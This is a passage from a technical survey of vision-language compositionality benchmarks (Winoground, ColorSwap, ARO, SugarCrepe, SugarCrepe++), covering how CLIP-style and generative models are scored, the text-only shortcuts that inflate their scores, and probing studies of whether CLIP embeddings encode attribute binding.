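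Setting the tagged items aside makes little difference to dual encoders' scores. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score for CLIP of 8.75% on all 400 items and 9.36% on the 171 untagged ones. The largest model tested, SigLIP 2-Giant, went from 13.25% to 15.20%, still below chance. The tagged items' extra demands therefore don't explain why these models fail. They may matter more for a model that handles word order well, since most of its remaining errors could come from ambiguous captions and tiny details.

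Diwan and colleagues also ranked all 800 captions by their similarity to each image. CLIP placed the right caption among the top ten for 78.4% of images, so it usually identified the subject of the picture. LXMERT, an older model, did so for only 15.6%, so its low Winoground score reflects a broader weakness. The researchers then added paraphrases, so that the two captions of an item no longer had to share all their words. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%. They concluded that the main difficulty is probably connecting the text to the image rather than telling the two captions apart.

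### Scoring whole pairings

The ambiguous items point to a weakness in the scoring. A person who sees both images and both captions can often work out the intended pairing even if one caption fits both pictures, but the models score each combination separately. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score understates ability for a related reason. It demands four separate victories, although an item has only two complete pairings, the right one and the swapped one. Their alternative, group matching, passes an item if the right pairing has the higher total:

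s₀₀ + s₁₁ > s₀₁ + s₁₀.

Random scores satisfy this half the time. The lightbulb item above passes, with 0.58 against 0.56. On Winoground the change has a large effect:

| Model | Group score | Group matching |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | 69.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |
| Random scores | 16.67% | 50.00% |

SigLIP is a dual encoder similar to CLIP. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is trained on the pairings it chose until it reproduces them, every item it matched correctly will also pass under the ordinary group score. But this training uses the test items themselves, so it only converts one score into the other and provides no new evidence of ability. The researchers also trained models repeatedly on their own choices, starting with the most confident ones. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67.00% to 72.50%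 without giving it any correct answers to learn from.

Much of the increase in the table comes from the higher chance level, but 60% on 400 items is still four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. CLIP's vectors therefore contain some information about the right pairing, which a pure bag of concepts would not contain.

Group matching is nevertheless an easier test, and it measures a different ability. Suppose a model scores the correct caption 0.04 higher than the wrong one for image 0, but 0.01 lower for image 1. The correct pairing has the higher total, so the model passes the item, even though it would choose the wrong caption for image 1 alone. Because each caption must be used exactly once, a larger margin on one image can outweigh a mistake on the other. This rule doesn't apply when someone asks a model about a single photograph.

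In *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026), CLIP ViT-B/32 matched 64.5% of the items under a criterion equivalent to group matching, but its text score was 31.0%. Every item that passes the text score also passes group matching, because adding the text score's two inequalities gives the inequality for group matching. In the 33.5% of items that passed only group matching, more than half of those CLIP matched, it did not score the correct caption above the other one for at least one image.

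Anudeep and Poddar propose a correction that averages the two caption vectors and removes from each image vector its component along this average. Because the caption vectors have equal length, their average is perpendicular to their difference, so each image remains more similar to the same caption as before. Its similarities to the two captions become equal in size and opposite in sign. If each image is more similar to its own caption, each caption must then be more similar to its own image, so the group score becomes equal to the original text score.

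With this correction, CLIP ViT-B/32 rises from 9.0% to 31.0%, and the five dual encoders tested score between 28.25% and 37.25%, compared with 25% for random scores. This seems the fairer measure of binding, because it removes the advantage one image has with both captions, which is unrelated to binding, but still requires a correct choice for each image. The dual encoders do slightly better than chance, which is better than their group scores suggest and much worse than group matching suggests.

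The comparison with people also needs adjusting. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above the human score of 85.5%, but the human figure is an ordinary group score. The crowd workers passed the text score on 89.5% of items, so they would have passed group matching on at least that many. GPT-4.1 therefore leads by less than two points, if at all.

### Generative models and how to score them

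A generative model outputs text, so researchers need a way to get a similarity score from it. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) uses VQAScore, the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows a given caption. The model scores one image and one caption at a time, so the chance levels stay the same. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that CLIP-FlanT5, the best model scored this way at the time, reached 46.0% on Winoground. GPT-4.1's 69.75% comes from the same method.

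| Model | Group score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | Likelihood of "Yes" |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0% | Probability of "Yes" |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.8% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with caption analysis | 66.0% | Unclear |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | Probability of "Yes" |

The two Qwen3 results are from Bhattacharya (2026), *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*. For the higher result, a program split each caption into relations such as "dog, chasing, cat". The model picked out the relations it could detect in the image, then judged the match. Bhattacharya describes the scoring as a cosine similarity in one place and as the probability of "yes" in another, so it is unclear how comparable these figures are to GPT-4.1's.

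Anudeep and Poddar report a text score of 46.75% for LLaVA-1.5, which uses a language model to read patch tokens from a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. Comparing single vectors from that type of encoder gives a text score of 28.25%. The patch tokens and the language model together thus improve the choice of caption for a given image, which no correction for differences between images can do.

Another method shows the model both options and asks it to choose. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) uses this method to test spatial relations and notes that scoring each pair separately is slightly harder. But random guessing scores lower when the model has to choose, because four independent choices are all correct only 1/16 of the time (6.25%). A model may also favour an option because of its position. *CompoSET* (2026), a newer benchmark with paired images and captions, found this bias in the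 commercial models it tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5% on that benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.0%, and some of their errors may come from the order of the options.

*CompoSET* scored open models by the probability they assigned to each caption given the image. Qwen2-VL chose the right image only 0.5% of the time, although open models scored this way passed the text score on 30% to 37% of items. Some images make every caption more probable, as image 0 does in the lightbulb example.

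Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it was the newest GPT model whose probabilities they could access. GPT-5's were not available at the time. The 69.75% is therefore a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 can do. Winoground has also been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen its items during training.

### ColorSwap: the same format with colours only

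*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) kept Winoground's format but swapped only colour words, so every item tests attribute binding. One caption might describe someone holding a yellow umbrella and wearing a white dress, and the other a white umbrella and a yellow dress. Image generators produced the pictures, and people picked out the correct ones because the generators often mixed up the colours. Of the 1,000 items, 300 are for testing.

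| Model | Text | Image | Group | Chance, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.67% | 14.67% | 11.67% | 16.67% |
| SigLIP | 61.67% | 37.00% | 30.33% | 16.67% |
| BLIP, comparing two vectors | 75.67% | 56.00% | 51.00% | 16.67% |
| BLIP, processing image and caption together | 94.67% | 89.00% | 87.33% | 16.67% |
| LLaVA-1.5, choosing between options | 69.67% | 54.33% | 42.00% | 6.25% |
| GPT-4V, choosing between options | 91.33% | 76.33% | 72.00% | 6.25% |

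BLIP can score an image-caption pair by processing the two together or by reducing each to a single vector and comparing the vectors. Its group score is 36 points higher when it processes them together. This suggests that reducing each to a single vector is a large part of the problem, although BLIP is also trained differently for the two methods.

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues measured a group score of 91.08% for GPT-4.1, which rose to 97.42% with group matching. SigLIP-B16's score rose from 30.33% to 88.00% the same way. The model's text score was about 62%, so in roughly a quarter of all items it matched the pairs correctly even though, for at least one image, it scored the wrong caption at least as high as the right one.

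Burapacheep and colleagues also trained CLIP on the 700 remaining ColorSwap items, which raised its group score from 11.67% to 63.00%. The same training lowered its Winoground score from 9.00% to 6.25%, so what CLIP learned about colours did not carry over to word order in general. The gain on colours is consistent with the failure that Lewis and colleagues found on held-out coloured shapes, because ColorSwap's random split does not keep the test combinations out of the training data, and CLIP may already have been trained on many of them. Both versions of each item also appear as correct answers in training, so the training does not favour one pairing over its swap.

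## ARO and SugarCrepe: telling a true caption from an altered one

Every item in Winoground or ColorSwap needs two pictures, one matching each caption, which someone has to find or generate. A test that is easier to build uses one photograph and two captions, the true one and a slightly altered copy. The model passes if it gives the true caption the higher score, so random scores pass half the time. If the alteration only rearranges words, a model that treats the caption as a pure bag of concepts gives both versions the same score, so it also performs at chance.

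Programs can alter thousands of captions, so these tests are much larger than Winoground. But the altered caption is never the right answer, so a model that can spot altered captions will do well whatever the picture shows. Winoground's paired format prevents this.

### The parts of ARO

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, short for Attribution, Relation and Order. The Attribution and Relation parts use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs labelled with objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

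ARO's attribution part tests attribute binding with 28,748 items. A program finds two fairly large objects with different attributes, crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains both, and fills in a template to produce a true caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door". The altered caption swaps the attributes, giving "the open cat and the crouched door".

The relation part has 23,937 items covering 48 relations. It swaps the objects in each caption, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". The order part takes captions from two other photograph collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and scrambles each in four ways. The model has to pick the original from the five versions, so chance accuracy is 20%.

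| Model | Attribution | Relation | COCO order | Flickr30k order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 59% | 46% | 60% |
| BLIP | 88% | 59% | 32% | 37% |
| X-VLM | 87% | 73% | 36% | 47% |
| FLAVA | 73% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Random scores | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

CLIP's 62% on attribution is close to what a model that treated each caption as a bag of concepts would score. FLAVA's 4% on COCO order is well below the 20% or so that a model ignoring word order would score. FLAVA must therefore consistently rate some of the scrambled captions higher than the true one because of their wording, regardless of the picture.

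### Why contrastive training doesn't require binding

The wrong captions in a CLIP training batch belong to other, mostly unrelated images. CLIP can usually match a photograph of a brown dog with a white frisbee to its caption because no other caption in the batch mentions a dog and a frisbee. It would need to encode which of them is brown only if the batch also contained a white dog with a brown frisbee, which rarely happens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore argue that representing images and captions as bags of concepts is a good strategy for this kind of training.

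To test how well models do without word order, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in the COCO test set and had models search for the captions that belong to each of its 5,000 images. BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81.4% of the images when the captions were intact and for 69.0% when they were scrambled. CLIP dropped from 50.3% to 34.1%. They call such losses marginal, which is hard to accept for CLIP, since it lost about a third of its correct matches. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of scrambled text rather than the missing order. Still, an unordered list of words was often enough to pick out the right caption among thousands, so a model can often succeed at this kind of matching without learning which attribute goes with which object.

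### NegCLIP: training on swapped captions

If ordinary batches rarely contain captions that differ only in their pairings, one remedy is to add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a program to swap two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in each caption in COCO's training set. These slightly altered, wrong captions are called hard negatives. A batch of N images then has 2N captions, half of them altered, and the model has to pick each image's true caption from all 2N. Because the altered captions match no image, the model isn't trained to pick an image for them. The researchers also added photographs that closely resemble those already in the batch.

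Including swapped captions in training limits how low the penalty can go for a model that treats a caption as a bag of concepts. Training converts each image's similarities to the captions into probabilities, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the image's own caption. If the true caption and its swapped copy always tie, the true one gets a probability of at most 1/2, so the penalty is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Without the swapped copy, the penalty could approach zero.

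Fine-tuning CLIP in this way produced NegCLIP. It scored 71% on attribution, 81% on relations, 86% on COCO order and 91% on Flickr30k order. Fine-tuning on the same photographs without hard negatives gave 65%, 63%, 36% and 50%, so most of the improvement came from the altered captions.

The results for individual relations are less encouraging. NegCLIP's accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 58% to 97% on "sitting on", but only from 49% to 50% on "to the left of", and it fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". NegCLIP improved on relations where the text alone is enough to identify the true caption. Someone who has never seen the photograph can tell that a man is wearing a shirt and not the reverse, but can't tell whether the man is to the left of a tree. This is easy to miss in the overall score because it averages over the 48 relations, so "left" and "right" count as only two relations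 even though they make up 65% of the items.

### Scoring well without the image

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this shortcut directly in *SUGARCREPE*. They gave the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks to two text-only models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a model that checks grammar. On nine of the ten tasks, choosing the caption with the higher score beat all 17 versions of CLIP they tested.

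*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists these scores for ARO and adds two stronger tests. The first picks the caption to which OPT, an ordinary language model, assigns the higher probability. The second runs BLIP as a caption writer on images of random noise, so that only the text can affect the result.

| Model | Attribution | Relation | COCO order | Flickr30k order |
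|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, no image | 82.6% | 61.7% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Grammar model, no image | 58.4% | 59.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| OPT, no image | 79.8% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| BLIP, noise image | 80.7% | 87.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| NegCLIP, real image | 71.0% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 91.0% |

A model that judges only how plausible a caption is, without using the image, beats NegCLIP on ARO's attribution test by more than 11 points. Most altered captions can be rejected this way because they describe unlikely things, such as an open cat and a crouched door. A high score on ARO is therefore weak evidence of binding. A low score is still informative, since CLIP's 62% shows that it neither bound attributes reliably nor made much use of plausibility.

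Hard-negative training can teach this shortcut. A dual encoder computes the caption's vector without using the image, so its text encoder can learn to map odd-sounding captions to vectors that match no image well. That would lower the training loss without improving the image encoder.

### SugarCrepe's repair

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove the shortcut. They started with true captions from COCO and proceeded in three stages.

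1. ChatGPT wrote the altered captions. Its instructions demanded a fluent and sensible sentence, and the researchers supplied worked examples.
2. People compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were still true. If "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa", for example, the second caption may also fit the picture.
3. A program balanced what was left. For each item, it subtracted the altered caption's plausibility score from the true caption's, did the same with the grammar scores, and used the two differences to place the item on a grid. Every cell of the grid has a mirror cell, in which the altered caption leads by about as much as the true one leads in the first. If one cell held 30 items and its mirror cell held 12, the program kept 12 from each.

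After the third stage, a true caption is no more likely than an altered one to have the higher plausibility or grammar score, so Vera and the grammar model pick the true caption between 49% and 50% of the time on every part of SugarCrepe.

The benchmark has 7,512 items of seven types:

| Type | What changes | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | An object | 1,652 |
| Replace | An attribute | 788 |
| Replace | A relation | 1,406 |
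| Swap | Two objects change places | 246 |
| Swap | Two attributes change places | 666 |
| Add | An extra object | 2,062 |
| Add | An extra attribute | 692 |

The replace and add types introduce a word that doesn't fit the picture. A model that represents the caption as a bag of concepts can reject "a red fire hydrant and a trash can on a city sidewalk" because the picture has no trash can. Only the swap type, which makes up 912 items (12% of the total), requires the model to represent which concepts go together. Swapping objects often changes who does what to whom, as in a caption where a man swings a racket while a group of people watches. The 666 attribute swaps come closest to testing attribute binding. One turns "a girl in white facing a man in black" into "a girl in black facing a man in white". An average over all of SugarCrepe therefore mostly measures whether a model can detect a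 word that doesn't fit the picture.

Another flaw of the add type is that the added phrase makes the caption longer. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that a model can score well here just by preferring the shorter caption, and that only 35 of these pairs have captions of equal length.

Swaps leave the length almost unchanged, but the true caption can still often be identified from the text alone. Lin and colleagues found that OPT, without an image, picks the right caption on 66.6% of SugarCrepe's swap items, and that BLIP with a noise image reaches 77.1%. CLIP scores 63.3% with the real image. The balancing step cancelled the cues that Vera and the grammar model could detect, but a different text model can pick up others, possibly style, since people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the altered ones. Anudeep and Poddar cite later work by Udandarao and colleagues, who found that simple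 rules that ignore the image do about as well as CLIP on most benchmarks with one image and two captions.

### How much of the hard-negative gain was left

To see whether earlier progress held up on the repaired benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP on two sets of altered captions for COCO photographs. They made one set with the older rule-based programs, and the other was SugarCrepe.

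| Model | Swap, older captions | Swap, SugarCrepe | Replace, older captions | Replace, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 71.6% | 63.3% | 75.7% | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuned on COCO, no hard negatives | 68.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Fine-tuned with swapped captions | 94.5% | 76.2% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Fine-tuned with replaced words | 90.0% | 74.9% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% |

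Ordinary fine-tuning is the right baseline because it shows what the models learn from COCO alone. Compared with that baseline, training on swapped captions adds 25.7 points on the older swap items and 5.4 on SugarCrepe's. Training on replaced words adds 17.5 points on the older replace items and 3.5 on SugarCrepe's. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to exploit the oddities of rule-based captions.

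The remaining 5.4 points may include some real binding, but this test can't confirm it. The best of these models scores 76.2% on the swap items with the image, slightly below BLIP's score with noise.

### When the altered caption is also true

A model that has learned to spot altered captions should have trouble with an alteration that doesn't change the meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a second true caption to each of ARO's attribution items by swapping the two phrases in the original. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". The model passes only if it scores both true captions higher than the false one, "the open cat and the crouched door". A model that scores captions at random passes a third of the time, because the false caption has to score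 lowest of the three.

On these items CLIP falls from 60.5% with one true caption to 49.6% with two, and NegCLIP from 70.9% to 56.7%. A model that scored captions at random would drop by even more, from 50% to 33.3%, so comparing the two models is more useful than looking at the size of the drops, which Kamath and colleagues emphasise. NegCLIP keeps most of its lead over CLIP, which shrinks from 10.4 points to 7.1. However, the false captions are still ARO's and many are implausible, so the remaining lead could reflect how plausible the captions are rather than how well they match the image.

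The effect is much stronger for replaced words, where the second true caption substitutes a word of similar meaning, such as "near" for "next to". DAC-LLM, another version of CLIP trained with hard negatives, scores 87.6% with one true caption, against 61.6% for CLIP. With two true captions, DAC-LLM scores 48.9% and CLIP 46.8%. On average, DAC-LLM gives the original caption a similarity of 0.160, the false caption 0.134 and the second true caption 0.131. It has learned to give a caption a lower similarity when the wording changes, even if the caption remains true.

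Kamath and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every altered caption is wrong. When they added true paraphrases to the training, the score with two true captions rose from 55.7% to 58.0% on the replaced words, but only from 60.5% to 61.1% on the attribute swaps. People got all of the attribute swaps right.

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) extends SugarCrepe in the same way. A language model paraphrased each true caption more freely, and two experts corrected the paraphrases. The 4,757 items cover the replace and swap types, with 666 attribute swaps as before. The model being tested again has to score both true captions above the false one.

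Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, tested many dual encoders on the attribute swaps in both benchmarks. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of items on which the model preferred the original caption, but not the paraphrase, to the false caption.

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Fails only on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 71.5% | 56.3% | 15.2% |
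| NegCLIP | 75.4% | 55.0% | 20.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.2% | 32.9% | 41.3% |
| CE-CLIP | 77.0% | 32.3% | 44.7% |
| CLIC | 74.0% | 62.2% | 11.8% |
| Random scores | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Of these five models, CE-CLIP scores highest on SugarCrepe and lowest on SugarCrepe++. It recognises the original caption but not its paraphrase on nearly half the items, far more than random scores would produce. CLIC was also trained with hard negatives but doesn't have this problem, so such training doesn't always cause it.

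NegCLIP does better on these benchmarks than its reputation suggests. In tests by Dumpala and colleagues, it beats CLIP on attribute swaps by 11.9 points on SugarCrepe and 12.8 points on SugarCrepe++. On replaced relations, it scores lower than CLIP on SugarCrepe++ (52.3% against 56.3%), although it scores higher on the same items in SugarCrepe.

Dumpala and colleagues also tested the text encoders alone. An encoder passes if the vectors of the two true captions are more similar to each other than either is to the vector of the false one. On attribute swaps, CLIP passed 33.0% of the time, no better than chance, and NegCLIP passed 56.5% of the time. People found the false caption 93.3% of the time without seeing the image, which is possible because it is the only one of the three with a different meaning.

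This creates a new shortcut for models that read all the captions together. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) tests GPT-4o and two other models on SugarCrepe++ by listing the three captions in one prompt. A model that reads well can then find the odd one out without using the image. Scoring each caption separately avoids this.

### Discounting captions that are likely anyway

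A generative model can score a caption by the probability of writing it for the image. It multiplies the probability of each word (strictly, each token) given the image and the words before it. The result depends on the picture, but it also depends on how common the sentence is. Lin and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the caption's probability without the image:

score = P(t | i) / P(t)^α

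Here t is the caption, i is the image, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the discount. They estimate P(t) by running the model on one to three images of random noise. In practice they use the average log-probability per token, so that a caption's length matters less.

Suppose a photograph shows a blue banana and a yellow cup. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Caption | P(t \| i) | P(t) | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
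|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a blue banana and a yellow cup" | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 20 |
| "a yellow banana and a blue cup" | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.095 | 3 |

Without a discount, the false caption scores higher because yellow bananas are much more common. The image makes the true caption 20 times as probable and the false one only three times as probable, so a full discount reverses the choice. In this example, any α above about 0.18 is enough to reverse it.

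This works because, by Bayes' rule, P(t | i) is proportional to P(i | t) × P(t), so dividing by P(t) leaves P(i | t), which measures how well the caption accounts for the image. A full discount is right if the true and false captions are equally common in general. If the false captions are mostly nonsense, as in ARO's order part, the model's preference for common sentences helps, and removing it lowers the score. BLIP's score on Flickr30k order falls from 99.5% with no discount to 44.5% with a full one.

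The discount helps on Winoground because preferring common sentences gives no advantage there. It raises LLaVA-1.5's text score from 36.3% to 44.3%. The image score stays at 37.0% because it compares two images with the same caption, and the discount is the same for both.

Lin and colleagues place SugarCrepe among the benchmarks that benefit from the correction, but a full discount lowers BLIP's swap score from 91.0% to 85.5%. The score improves, to 92.4%, only when they choose α using labelled examples. This is to be expected if the true captions are still recognisable from the text, as BLIP's 77.1% with noise images suggests. Tuning α for the best score keeps whatever part of the text preference helps on the benchmark, so 85.5% is a better estimate of what BLIP gets from the picture. That is still well above CLIP's 63.3%.

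### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer dual encoders do better on swapped attributes but still score below people. Pham and colleagues' C²LIP, a version of SigLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives, scored highest of the models they compared on this type. They extract short phrases such as "a red couch" from each caption and train the model to match the image with each phrase separately. Many other photographs contain a couch and something red, so detecting the two features separately is less likely to be enough to find the right match than it is with a long caption.

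| Model | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| C²LIP | 67.3% | 78.8% |
| Frozen generative model | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| People | 99% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data accounts for 2.7 points of C²LIP's 7.3-point advantage over SigLIP on attributes. The rest persists when the benchmark adds paraphrases, since C²LIP scores 66.2% on the attribute swaps in SugarCrepe++, compared with 56.3% for SigLIP.

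The generative model's scores come from *The Gate Always Closes* (2026), which scores captions by their likelihood. Some of the model's lead may reflect the text preference that Lin and colleagues correct for. The model picks the right caption on only 47.0% of the items with an added object, where choosing the shorter caption would nearly always work. It is very unlikely to be worse at noticing that an object is missing from the image than at binding attributes, so the scoring method probably favours longer captions.

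Pham and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by connecting SigLIP's vision encoder to a language model in the style of LLaVA. They score each caption with VQAScore, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes, instead of the probability that it generates the caption. The swap score rises from 65.8% for SigLIP's single vectors to 77.0%, and on SugarCrepe++ from 48.0% to 55.4%. The vision encoder is the same, so its image tokens must contain the information needed to correct much of what SigLIP gets wrong.

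Even a clean swap score mixes failures to recognise a concept with failures to combine concepts correctly, as does a score on rendered scenes. To separate them, *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) tests each concept in a minimal context and in the full caption, and measures how much accuracy drops from the first to the second.

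## Why CLIP mismatches images and captions although its embeddings contain the bindings

When CLIP has to choose between a caption and a copy with the attributes swapped, it often does little better than guessing. The failure could lie in the image embedding, the caption embedding or the comparison between them, and the score doesn't show which. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, examined the two embeddings separately. They found that both contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but that the cosine similarity between them doesn't capture it.

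### Probing the image and the caption separately

Koishigarina and colleagues used scenes with two objects. One set of images follows CLEVR, with cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. Another, PUG:SPARE, shows realistic-looking animals of 12 kinds, also in eight colours. The researchers made PUG:SPARE because a probe could have used position to guess an animal's attributes in an older set, where the animal on the left was always blue or covered in grass and the one on the right was red or made of stone.

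Each linear probe learned to predict the colour of one shape or animal from CLIP's vector. The probe for cubes should output "red" for a red cube beside a blue cylinder. Some probes were trained on image vectors and others on caption vectors. The test scenes combined coloured objects that had not appeared together in training, although each had appeared with other objects.

| | Rendered shapes | Animals (PUG:SPARE) |
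|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image vector | 96% | 95% |
| Probe on the caption vector | 100% | 100% |
| Best score for a bag of concepts | 56% | 50% |
| CLIP choosing between right and swapped caption | 58% | 50% |

A bag of concepts identifies the two colours in a scene but not which object has which, so it would give the right colour about half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight colours. It does slightly better on the rendered shapes because both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight. The probes exceed the bag-of-concepts score by at least 40 points, so neither vector is a pure bag of concepts.

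With up to ten objects in a scene, the caption probes stayed above 80%, while the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Part of this fall comes from stricter scoring, because a crowded scene can contain several cubes and the probe has to get all their colours right.

Koishigarina and colleagues also adapted the search task that Campbell and colleagues had given to generative models. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the task is to detect whether it also contains a red sphere. A probe on CLIP's image vector was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. CLIP itself performed at chance when it compared the picture with captions that did or did not mention a red sphere.

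In principle, a probe could solve this task by counting, without any binding information. A scene of red cubes and green spheres has as many red objects as cubes. Adding a red sphere makes one more red object than cubes, which a probe could detect from exact totals. CLIP's vector is unlikely to record such exact totals for dozens of objects, but the colour-naming probes are clearer evidence of binding.

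### LABCLIP: realigning the two vectors with one matrix

As the first section noted, the comparison can miss a pairing that the two encoders store in different coordinates. Suppose that the first four positions of a vector stand for red, blue, square and circle, and that the image encoder records the pairing in a fifth position and the text encoder in a sixth:

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Image of a red square and a blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
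| Right caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) |
| Swapped caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) |

Multiplying the image vector and each caption vector position by position and adding the products gives 4 for both captions. If a matrix first moves the sixth number of each caption vector into the fifth position, the correct caption scores 5 and the swapped one scores 3.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix and called the result LABCLIP. It replaces CLIP's comparison v · t with v · (At), where v is the image vector, t is the caption vector and A is the matrix. They left CLIP unchanged and trained A on images with correct and swapped captions. This raised accuracy from 58% to 95% on the rendered shapes and from 50% to 94% on the animals.

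The matrix could not have reached this score by learning which captions are usually correct. If the researchers split the scenes at random, about four in five test scenes had their swapped version in the training data. For those scenes, the swapped caption had been a correct answer in training, and the scene's own caption had appeared only as an incorrect one. Favoring captions that were correct in training would therefore have pushed the score below 50%.

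The probes' weights also suggest misalignment. A linear probe has a list of weights for each answer, and if these were similar for the image and caption probes, the two encoders would be storing the pairing in similar directions. After the realignment, the cosine similarity between the weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75 for the rendered shapes and from 0.09 to 0.65 for the animals.

LABCLIP's main weakness is new combinations of colour and shape. On the data of Lewis and colleagues, where some coloured shapes never occur in training, it scored 1.29%, compared with 0.25% for their fine-tuned CLIP. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same data so that every coloured shape appeared in training, it scored 94.3%. The 1.29% shows that LABCLIP's matrix had not learned a rule that works for any colour and shape, but the vectors may still contain the pairing, because the original split also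 penalises a preference for labels that were right in training.

The results on photographs are harder to interpret. These are for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32, with both versions of the matrix trained on COCO:

| | ARO, attribution | ARO, relation | SugarCrepe, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| Matrix trained without swapped captions | 64% | 59% | 69% |
| Matrix trained with swapped captions | 69% | 82% | 74% |
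| NegCLIP, with the whole network retrained | 71% | 81% | 75% |

Training one matrix thus achieves nearly as much as retraining the whole network. But the matrix may have learned to penalise odd-sounding captions, the same shortcut that models learn from other hard-negative training. On Winoground, whose paired format prevents this, Anudeep and Poddar found that a learned scorer of the same mathematical form gained less than one point. The realignment also lowers accuracy in object recognition. LABCLIP trained on COCO recognises the object in 46% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 56% for CLIP.

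### Scene vectors as sums of object vectors

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, investigated the form in which CLIP's vectors store the pairing. They found that the vector for a scene is close to the sum of one vector per object:

f(red cube, blue sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

They estimated an object's vector in two ways. The simpler method averages the vectors of all scenes that contain the object, and the other computes a separate average for each position the object can occupy. They then measured how well the sums reproduce the real scene vectors with R², the share of the variation between scenes that the sums account for. Each cell in the table gives R² for the simpler method first, then for the separate averages.

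| Parts added together | Images (PUG:SPARE) | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per object | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| One vector per feature | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| One vector per object, untrained network | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.69 |

A sum of object vectors can preserve the pairing of colours and shapes if each object's vector contains something that its separate feature vectors do not supply. Without this extra part, u(red cube) would be just u(red) + u(cube), and exchanging the colours of two objects would leave the total unchanged. The table suggests that the extra part exists but is small for captions, where features alone account for 83% of the variation.

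As a further test, Uselis and colleagues edited scene vectors by arithmetic. Subtracting u(red cube) from a scene's vector and adding u(green cube) should produce the vector of the same scene with a green cube. For CLIP on rendered shapes, the real scene closest to the result was the intended one in virtually every case. Object vectors taken from pictures of a single object worked almost as well, at 97%.

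However, those figures are for scenes whose two objects share no feature. When the objects did share one, such as both being red or both being cubes, the edit led to the intended scene only 38% of the time, and 10% with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. The simple sum therefore describes scenes with shared features poorly. Campbell and colleagues also found that generative models made the most errors on such scenes.

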